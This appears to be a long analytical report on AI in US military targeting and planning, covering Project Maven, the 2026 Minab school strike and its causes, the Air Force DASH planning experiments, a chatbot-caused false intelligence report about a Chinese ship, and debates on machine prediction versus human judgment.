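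Maven's early problems are another reason to doubt that it caused much of the rise, at least at first. Manson told Hendrix that the early algorithms in Somalia judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes flickered on and off. They also marked everything in sight. The analysts found this distracting and very quickly stopped using them. The project then sent someone to work alongside the analysts, who gradually returned to the software, and it eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. Some of the strikes counted after Maven's introduction must therefore have relied little or not at all on AI, but the number that used it is classified.

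The casualty counts are disputed too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents with reasonably good evidence, while US forces admit to five. Shabibi's minimums total 104 in four years, which exceeds Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole period, so they probably include some reports with weaker evidence.

The comparison can test the claim that AI makes strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced the risk to civilians, deaths per strike should have fallen unless something else pushed them up. They did not fall, which is some evidence against a large early benefit, but the looser rules could have hidden a small benefit.

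Palantir replied that its technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article carried no response from the Pentagon. In March, however, a military spokesperson had responded to an earlier investigation, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by saying that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. That is hard to reconcile with a Central Command official's public statement in 2024, recounted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, that computer vision was helping to find threats to target. The military later concluded that one of those strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians.

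### Which checks went with the staff

Maven mainly took over clerical work. Staff no longer have to watch every hour of video, count vehicles, collect printouts from different terminals, or copy coordinates from one system into another. Some of this work caused mistakes, and Probasco describes the manual process as full of opportunities for error.

But when a target passed between many people, each handover also gave another person a chance to notice an error. No document describes these handovers as checks, and it is impossible to say how many errors they caught. When everyone looks at the same map, an outdated entry is equally convincing to the analyst, the lawyer and the commander. Their agreement is then little evidence that the target is correct, as in 2003, when several Patriot crews saw the same false missile. The war's worst known strike on civilians appears to have resulted from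 outdated intelligence that still showed a school in the Iranian town of Minab as part of a military base.

People still confirm the label, judge whether the attack is lawful, and approve it, but they have less time for each decision because the software supplies targets faster than a smaller staff can examine them. In the exercises, soldiers noticed when changes in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and operators sometimes switched off algorithms that had got worse. To do that, they had to know what the right answer looked like, and they learn this by doing the kind of image analysis that Maven now does for them.

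Other checks weakened for reasons unrelated to software. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems and its work on assessing risks to civilians. Lawfare blames mistaken strikes on a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI is part of it.

Maven does not require a staff of twenty. A command could keep 200 people and let the software gather the information. At the average pace of the Iran war, that would leave seven hours of staff time for each target, much of which could go to trying to prove the target wrong. The command could also record which strikes used AI and how they turned out. This should be easy, since the system already handles the request, the approval and the damage report. Without such a record, the military cannot find out whether the people it removed were catching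 mistakes.

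## The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and had once belonged to it. American targeting records still listed the building as military.

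The US government has not formally accepted blame, but in March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. Later reports citing American officials agree. According to these reports, the Maven targeting software recommended the target, and people reviewed and approved it. Nobody who handled the target in the weeks before the strike is known to have noticed the school.

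### The morning of the strike

Saturday is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers heard at about 9.40 a.m. that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to pick up their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10.15. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

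*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the provincial governor, who put the strike at 10.45. Witnesses in accounts collected by Airwars (2026) put it later. A teacher who was in the yard with the youngest pupils remembered 11.16, and the first reports on social media came shortly after 11.30. The later time seems more likely, though Iran shut down the internet that day, which may have delayed the posts. The teacher said a second missile hit less than a minute after the first, so nobody could have looked at the damage and called off the second.

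Satellite images show damage to at least five buildings in the compound. Michael Page of Human Rights Watch told TIME (2026) that the strike on the school appeared to be "precisely targeted". If so, the planners chose the wrong target, and the missiles hit it as directed rather than straying from the base next door.

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. In April, the prosecutor of Minab county announced a final toll of 156, down from 168: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

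Some reports still give higher figures. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Zachary Cohen attributes a count of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media. That count probably mistakes the early total of 168 for the number of children. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180 dead. The figures near 157 are the most reliable, since Airwars checked names against independent sources and the prosecutor had no obvious reason to understate the toll. The school taught both sexes, although many reports call it a girls' school, and 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys.

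### How a school stayed on the target list

The building changed over several years, but its entry in the American records stayed the same. The table combines satellite evidence from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, and Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, as summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

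| Date | What an observer could see | The official American target record |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One compound containing the base and the future school | Military site |
| 2015–16 | A barrier between the two, and a separate entrance | Military site |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Military site |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices the changes | Military site |
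| February 2026 | A working school with its own website | Military site |

The analyst recorded the discovery in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, explains that MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's watchdog had criticised MIDB's shortcomings in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who prepare files on targets did not know the building was a school.

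The New Arab, summarising CNN's reporting, credits a surveillance tool with spotting the changes and does not mention an analyst. Both versions may describe the same discovery. In either case, an analyst or a surveillance tool in the American system had spotted the changes seven years before the strike.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that planners used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019. If so, it probably showed the painted walls and the playground. Planners may therefore have been able to catch the mistake with the imagery they had, though newer imagery would have made this easier.

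Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls the changes in the satellite images subtle. TIME wrote that the building was "clearly a school" to anyone who looked. Both descriptions could be fair, because someone confirming that a naval base is still there can easily miss a playground that would be obvious to someone asking whether children use the building.

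The school was much easier to identify from sources outside the military's files. An internet search would have found it, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it by scanning Iranian business listings.

### Who reviewed the target

Under the usual procedure, several people have a chance to object to a target. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance. Central Command keeps a list of these that goes back decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers go over the targets again. If something looks odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

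Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target, an optional step called target vetting. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

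Ground News' *Initial Pentagon findings suggest ‘targeting mistake’ led to U.S. missile strike* says Central Command produced the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data and did not check them against imagery from the government's mapping agency. This fits the other accounts but is weaker evidence, because it is an aggregator's summary of reports from March.

Cohen reported for CNN in July that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

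The public does not know who gave the final approval. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that a person made the decision. He was speaking as an outsider, but he is probably right, because American procedure requires human approval and no report has suggested that the software launched anything.

### Old data, trust in Maven, staff cuts or haste

The published accounts emphasise different causes. They mostly fit together, because each explains a different part of what happened.

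| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Old data and human oversight | Why the school was on the list, and why a lawyer reading the file would see a military site | Why nobody updated data that carried warnings |
| Over-reliance on Maven | Why staff did not recheck what the software recommended | Why the record was wrong to begin with |
| Cuts to civilian-protection staff | Why no specialist examined the site | Why nobody had corrected the record before the cuts |
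| Commanders in a hurry | Why the warnings had no effect | Why nothing singled out this building |

Albergotti's article appeared in March, when many people suspected that Anthropic's Claude, the language model connected to Maven, had picked the school. The article's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than analysts, including public web pages. The Washington Post (2026) had also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

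This explanation is right about where the mistake began, since the building's military label predated Project Maven. The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is much weaker, because Maven was available and recommended the site without flagging the error. Software that can search the web can prevent such a mistake only if someone has set it to search for schools.

Bloomberg's September account drew on people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's summary, they described old intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab.

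That is a type of automation bias called an error of omission. Staff also seem to have misunderstood who was doing the check. Those who took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance were relying on Palantir's software to catch errors, but the company told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

Bloomberg reported over-reliance on Maven as one of several causes, and the Pentagon has published no findings. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" therefore overstates this evidence.

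CNN reported that the target-development software warned staff that the data were old. This is hard to reconcile with Maven giving no alert while other staff were waiting for one. The warnings may have appeared in the older databases and not carried over into Maven. Or Maven may have passed on the age of the data but not detected that this particular record was wrong. It is unclear from the published accounts which explanation, if either, is correct.

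A warning that intelligence was old may also have been too common to be useful. Suppose 700 of the first day's 1,000 targets had old intelligence. With a warning on all 700, commanders would have known that the list as a whole was risky, but the warnings would not have singled out the school. Commanders could still have delayed strikes on the sites nearest to homes, or asked for new pictures of all of them.

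### The cuts to civilian protection

In 2022 the Pentagon began building a staff to prevent this kind of mistake. It hired about 166 people across the department, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Congress directed the creation of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office whose work included updating the "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected places.

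Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut most of this. Erfan, summarizing Bloomberg, reports a cut of roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, which fits Crootof's figure for the original staff. Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Wes Bryant, who worked at the centre from 2024, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on the no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. But Bryant also said that while he was there, it was well known inside the Pentagon that the list was out of date. So the larger staff had not yet fixed the problem and might have missed this school too.

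The cuts still made it much less likely that anyone would catch the mistake. If a specialist needs half an hour to look at recent pictures of a site and search for it online, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours. Working 12 hours a day, ten people could finish in just over four days, but one person would need about six weeks.

There is also some evidence that protecting civilians need not make a force less effective. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations missions there harmed fewer civilians, more of the missions succeeded. Better intelligence may explain both changes, but the link doesn't suggest that protecting civilians made missions fail.

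### Was the approval nominal?

The final officer's approval at Minab was probably nominal. That officer would have had a file that labeled the target as military, and earlier reviewers had let it through. According to Albergotti, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new pictures.

Time was also short. Ten reviewers working 12 hours a day over the last 48 hours would have had about 14 minutes for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. That might be enough for an internet search, but not for a careful comparison of images along with the other checks. This estimate assumes that nobody had done the work earlier, though a fixed site like Minab could have been checked years before.

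If CNN's sources are right, the senior commanders knew the intelligence was old and had the authority to order new checks, but chose to go ahead. They did not know that the building was a school, but they made a real decision to accept the risk of approving targets without current information, even if the approval lower down was a formality.

The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they were not under a deadline set by the enemy, as a ship's crew is when a missile is incoming. Commanders may have feared that Iran would move boats or weapons out of its bases after the first strikes. That is a reason to hit some naval sites early, but a weaker reason to hit every building on a list without checking it, because a building confirmed as a storehouse could usually still have been hit the next day.

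In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, who thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up. The commanders at Minab could have slowed down, and more automation would have allowed an even faster attack based on the same record.

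Replacing the approving officer with a machine would not have helped if the machine used the same database record. An autonomous missile ordered to destroy the military buildings in the compound would have hit the school for the same reason. Neither the officer nor any other part of the process that depended on the database added much accuracy.

### An investigation without a published result

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the U.S. military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike did, and that they pointed to American responsibility. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reported in March that a formal investigation would include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike.

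A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the findings in April. Central Command then held on to them. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end". The military has acknowledged that the attack on the school "correlated" with American strikes on the base. An official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine mistakes that went back years and involved several layers of the process.

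The third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources call this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. They say leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost the job. Another official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the investigators' findings, so commanders still bombing Iran may not have been able to learn from them.

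Just Security warns that senior leaders' attitudes can affect what a military investigation covers and what it finds. This investigation faced plenty of pressure. In June Trump said, "I don't think it was us." By July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but doubted that anyone could ever establish what happened.

Members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Most were Democrats, although Republican senator Mike Rounds also said he expected a full report. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio.

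In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed reporting that the Pentagon would not publish its report on the strike until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and the report had still not appeared by early December. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

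The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...", though this finding is not a conviction. Crootof writes that nobody should be criminally liable for an act in war unless someone acted wilfully, which leaves most accidents outside criminal law. The report that commanders ignored warnings therefore also matters legally, because it bears on how innocent the mistake was.

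No one involved is publicly known to have been punished. On 6 December, Iran's state broadcaster Press TV reported that a lawsuit had been filed (*Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice*, 2026). Any claim for compensation will be difficult because, as Crootof notes, neither international nor American law provides a remedy for civilians whom a military harms by accident.

### Can AI check targets that AI helped to choose?

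Central Command has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the Maven software, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more public information about civilian activity near targets. Palantir has since made civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

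Whether a check helps depends mostly on where it gets its data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 targets on a list are civilian buildings. The database is wrong in 15 cases, and in the other five it is right but someone has made a slip, such as copying the wrong coordinates. A reviewer who works only from the database catches 80 percent of the slips and none of the database errors. A reviewer with current outside information catches 80 percent of both.

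| Checks on the list | Civilian buildings left, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One review from the database | 16 |
| Two reviews from the database | 15.2 |
| Five reviews from the database | 15.0 |
| One review from the database and one from outside information | 3.2 |

More generally, if *s* is the share of errors in the common data and each of *n* reviews catches a share *c* of the rest, the share that gets through is

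*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

However many reviews the force adds, the result never falls below *s*. It makes no difference whether the reviewers are lawyers, analysts or programs.

Some of Maven's new functions, such as searching public sources, bring in evidence from outside the target database, while others recheck existing intelligence. A comparison with online maps or business listings would very likely have flagged the Minab school, as would current satellite images. If Maven rereads only the old intelligence, it can find contradictions but cannot detect a change that the intelligence does not record.

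Internal contradictions are still worth looking for. Software with access to the 2019 note about Minab could have compared it with the official record. But the note was in a tool with no link to the target database, so the software would have needed a connection that the American military had failed to build for its own staff.

Outside information can also be false or incomplete. Iran could list a fake school on a public map to protect a base, and families sheltering in an abandoned barracks may not appear in any online source. Failing to find a school is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one.

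The new checks will also raise false alarms, which people will have to review. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are really schools, and that the software flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the genuine military sites. It would produce about 104 flags, of which four or five would be schools. Examining each flag for half an hour would take 52 hours in total. A team of ten could do that in half a day, while Central Command's one remaining specialist would need more than four days. The software would make a small team far more useful, but commanders would still need the team and would have to wait for its review.

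Before the war, commanders reportedly had warnings and bypassed them. Better alerts will not change that unless the rules forbid a strike until someone has resolved them. Staff may also search less carefully for civilian buildings once they know that Maven checks for them, and some already assumed before Minab that it did. The Pentagon could measure the benefit by running the new version of Maven on the target list from February to see whether it flags the school and how many real bases it also flags.

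Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building and an analyst removes it from that day's target list, the old label stays in the official record until somebody changes it there. The next planner who starts from that record could put the building back on a list. The analyst's discovery in 2019 also never reached the database from which others chose their targets.

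## AI planning aids in headquarters

Besides choosing targets, headquarters staff turn a commander's aim into a plan that sets out which units go where, in what order, and with what fuel and support. They usually draft several plans, called courses of action, and compare them before the commander picks one. Many officers spend years of their careers on planning. If software does it better, armed forces could need far fewer officers even if a human still approves every use of a weapon.

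### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to see how well software could help with such work. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in April where company and Air Force programmers built prototype tools alongside serving personnel.

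The second round, that summer, covered the narrower task of choosing an aircraft and a weapon to attack a given target. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews do this by hand, then wrote software to help. Crews with the software competed against crews without it. Major General Robert Claude, one of the officers involved, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three.

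The third round, in September, required more complete plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own dangers and need for tankers, reconnaissance and cyber support. Seven teams again supplied software, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 percent of the best software's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

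The table compares the two rounds. The second round's accuracy figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match an aircraft and weapon to a target | Plan a course of action with routes, timing and support |
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Time, people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
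| Workable plans | Software about level with people; one tool at 70% | 97% for the best software, 48% for people |

The 97 percent is the best software's score, while the 48 percent is what people typically achieved, so the two are not directly comparable. If the other six tools scored only 70 percent, like the weak one in the second round, the average for all seven would be about 74 percent, still far above the human result. The software was therefore probably ahead, but by less than the 49-point gap between the two figures. Henley doesn't say how many plans the judges scored or who the judges were.

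It is also odd that professionals got more than half of their plans wrong. A staff would normally correct a draft before showing it to a commander, so the 48 percent may be the rate for first drafts written under time pressure.

Some of the software's mistakes in the second round were elementary. General Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when the weapon could not detect its target. The third round is a poor test of whether the programmers had fixed this, because the simulation did not fully include weather, and the organisers told the players about closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, in the third round.

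Checking the software's plans uses up some of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes for each of ten plans, checking them all takes 20 minutes, longer than the crews in the second round needed to write three of their own. Checking only the two most promising takes four minutes and preserves most of the time saved. But two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans during a battle, so the software has to rank them, and the commander will usually choose from those ranked highest.

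Comparing plans that officers had corrected with plans the software made alone would show whether officers are redundant, but neither Henley nor The War Zone reports that comparison. If the best tool's plans work 97 percent of the time, an officer could raise that figure by at most three points and could easily lower it, as the West Point cadets would have done with a very accurate machine. But a workable plan may still be unfinished. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the third round as a sceptic, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

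The programmers had only two weeks to build the tools for the second round, and the Air Force found that a single change would have raised the weak tool from 70 percent to more than 90. It planned further rounds for 2026. The early mistakes are therefore a weak argument for keeping staff officers. A better argument would have to show that some part of planning still belongs to them even when all the software's plans work.

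### A false report about a Chinese ship

Staff also write the intelligence reports that commanders plan from. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

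American forces prepared to intercept the ship. CNN's article, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), cites two sources who said armed personnel were getting ready to board and two who said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials checked the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

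According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined it with public information and classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the report look like ordinary intelligence.

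CNN could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The use of classified intercepts suggests a government system, unless the analyst pasted them into a commercial one. CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented something or misread an ambiguous entry. It is also not public whether the analyst checked the answer or why the officials looked again. The Pentagon did not comment, and Central Command did not immediately reply to The Straits Times, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

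People caught the mistake, which is a reason to keep them. But a person had also passed it on, and the others noticed it only once aircraft were in the air. CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking AI output. If every AI-assisted report had to be labelled and include a copy of the original evidence, any reader could have checked the one fact on which the operation depended.

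### Cheaper predictions and harder choices

Commanders had to determine what the ship was carrying and whether stopping it was worth the risk of a clash with China. A perfect chatbot could have identified the cargo, but that would not have settled whether to stop the ship.

The best-known argument that AI will not make officers redundant rests on the difference between prediction and judgment. Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology, argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth.

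The argument comes from economics. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Similarly, AI makes predictions easier to produce, so armed forces will make many more of them, and each one is useful only if somebody has decided what to do about it.

Take a bomber sent to destroy a radar, with invented figures. The direct route gives it a better chance of success but also a greater chance of being lost. Let the destruction of the radar be worth *V* points and the loss of the aircraft cost *L* points. A plan's score is then

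(chance of destroying the radar × *V*) − (chance of losing the aircraft × *L*).

The table sets *V* at 10 points.

| Route | Chance of destroying the radar | Chance of losing the aircraft | Score if *L* is 15 | Score if *L* is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90% | 10% | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Long way round | 70% | 2% | 6.7 | 6.2 |

The direct route is better than the long one only if an aircraft and its crew are worth less than two and a half radars. Better software will improve the probability estimates, but data about radars can't determine how much a crew is worth. If the software generates 300 routes instead of two, and some pass over a town, someone also has to decide how much risk to the town is acceptable.

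Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over tasks with plenty of good data and a clear goal, including much of logistics. People have the advantage in strategy and command, where data are poor and goals are disputed. A clear goal combined with poor data is dangerous, because the machine will act on wrong information to reach the goal. Intelligence and planning tend to have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people in those areas to work with machines and audit them.

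The DASH results are compatible with this. The organisers gave the software a scenario and a commander's aim, which removed much of the difficulty that Goldfarb and Lindsay think will keep planners employed. The scores also covered whether a plan was workable, but not whether it would have beaten an enemy who reacted to it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy facing good software to change the problem, for example by feeding the software false data or using tactics it has never encountered.

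They also expect these judgments to spread down the ranks, so that even junior personnel will have to understand politics and know how to reprogram a faulty system. Giving more people a say in each decision can slow it down and make responsibility so diffuse that "everyone is responsible, and no one is".

### When software changes the plan

Self-tasking systems are a harder test for this argument because they change plans without human approval. Suppose the bomber is an uncrewed aircraft worth 15 points and is already flying the direct route. A new missile battery then appears, raising the chance of losing the aircraft from 10 to 25 percent. The score for the direct route falls to about 5.3, below the 6.7 for the longer route, so the software switches routes. It needs no officer to do this because only the prediction has changed, and the commander's values still apply.

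Suppose instead that the radar mattered because troops were going to land at dawn, and headquarters postpones the landing by a day. Destroying the radar tonight is now worth only 4 points. The direct route scores 2.1 and the long way 2.5, so the aircraft should switch to the long way, but software still using the old value will keep to the direct route. Someone has to notice that the purpose has changed and update the software.

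The person who sets the values could be anywhere and could set them for hundreds of aircraft. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this, writing that if people can specify their judgment precisely in advance, one act of judgment can cover many situations, which encourages an organisation to concentrate decisions at the top. Their argument therefore supports keeping the people who set the values, but it gives much less support for keeping mid-level officers, who mostly work out how to apply those values.

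Software could take over more of the intermediate planning than they suggest. The radar was worth 10 points because its loss would help the landing, and estimating how much it would help is a prediction. A program that modelled the whole campaign could work out the radar's value from the value of the landing, and lower it automatically when headquarters changed the date. Part of what seems like judgment to a squadron's planner is therefore prediction that such a program could do. People would still have to decide what the campaign was for and what harm they would accept.

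Johnson (2022) argues that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will become increasingly blurred. Software that cuts 300 plans to three must already have weighed aircraft against radars, perhaps using values a programmer chose. A commander who picks one of the three may believe that all the judgment was theirs. The program could make this mistake less likely by showing how the ranking changes if an aircraft is worth twice as much, or if the commander accepts less risk to civilians.

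### Can commanders write their judgment down beforehand?

Supporters of autonomy can answer that commanders already make many judgments in advance, as in rules of engagement. Lacey, the Marine Corps War College professor, wants staff to do the same before a war by writing an enormous statement of commander's intent. Language models have made this more practical because a commander can give them aims and limits in ordinary words instead of a point score.

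Instructions can come into conflict when circumstances change. A commander might order a radar silenced by dawn and the clinic next door left alone, only for the enemy to move the radar into the clinic's courtyard. A good subordinate would call the commander. A program can have a rule to do the same, but the rule is useless if the radio link is down, and somebody has to decide how serious a conflict must be before the program stops and requests instructions.

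Longer orders have more room for conflicting instructions. A document with *n* instructions contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might conflict, which is 45 pairs for ten instructions and almost 500,000 for a thousand. A good use for software would be to search for many of these conflicts in peacetime and flag them for officers to settle, though it could not find those that arise only in circumstances nobody has imagined.

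Gerras and Hill, who teach at the US Army War College, question whether officers would handle the unimagined cases any better than machines. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that even crude statistical formulas matched or beat experts' predictions. Experts such as firefighters can develop reliable intuition, but only with a fairly regular environment, frequent practice and quick feedback. War seldom provides these, and an officer is less likely than a machine to survive a bad mistake and learn from it. Gerras and Hill don't claim that machines are already better commanders, but they want researchers to treat the human advantage as a theory and try to disprove it.

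This weakens the case for officers' intuition more than it strengthens the case for machines. Statistical formulas do well when there are many past cases with known outcomes, and wars provide few of these. No record shows whether a general's rejected plan would have worked. Gerras and Hill point out that newer AI can learn from very few examples. That helps, but the force would still need a way to check whether the AI had learned the right thing.

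Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that command needs abduction, while machine learning can only do induction. Induction works from past cases. If the last fifty convoys on a road carried ammunition, the next one probably does too. Abduction looks for an explanation of something surprising. If a convoy has its headlights on, perhaps the enemy wants us to see it. Hunter and Bowen argue that no amount of data or computing power will turn induction into abduction. If they are right, a longer list of instructions would not help either, because the commander's job is to recognise when the list no longer fits.

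They also regard undecidability as a major obstacle. Some problems have no general method of solution, and they cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complicated enough to contain such problems, as war presumably is too.

Both arguments claim too much. Generals can't solve undecidable problems either, and they manage with good guesses. On abduction, language models readily propose explanations for puzzling facts. The chatbot did something like this when it combined the ship's manifest with intercepted messages and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. Its explanation was wrong, but that is a fault in reliability, which programmers can measure and may be able to improve. A fairer objection is that the DASH scores don't measure how often software notices that its instructions no longer fit the situation.

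Armed forces may also change their habits to suit the software. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a follow-up by Lindsay, predicts that forces that adopt AI will standardise more of their procedures so that it can work. Standard forms and fixed categories make a headquarters easier to automate, but they also make it easier for a bad report to pass as a good one, as the format did in the case of the Chinese ship.

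### How officers would learn to command

Even the most automated headquarters in these arguments has a few experienced people at the top, and they need some way to gain that experience. At present, officers learn to command partly by doing staff work for someone else. A captain who has planned thirty road moves, for example, knows how long a column takes to cross a bridge and can see when a timetable is too optimistic.

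Kahn describes the hoped-for effect of AI as "cognitive offloading", in which software takes over technical and tactical detail and people spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether a plan complies with the law of war. But today's senior officers spent years on that detail before making such choices. To reject the infrared weapon in the DASH example, an officer has to know that cloud can blind it, and matching weapons to targets by hand is one way to learn that.

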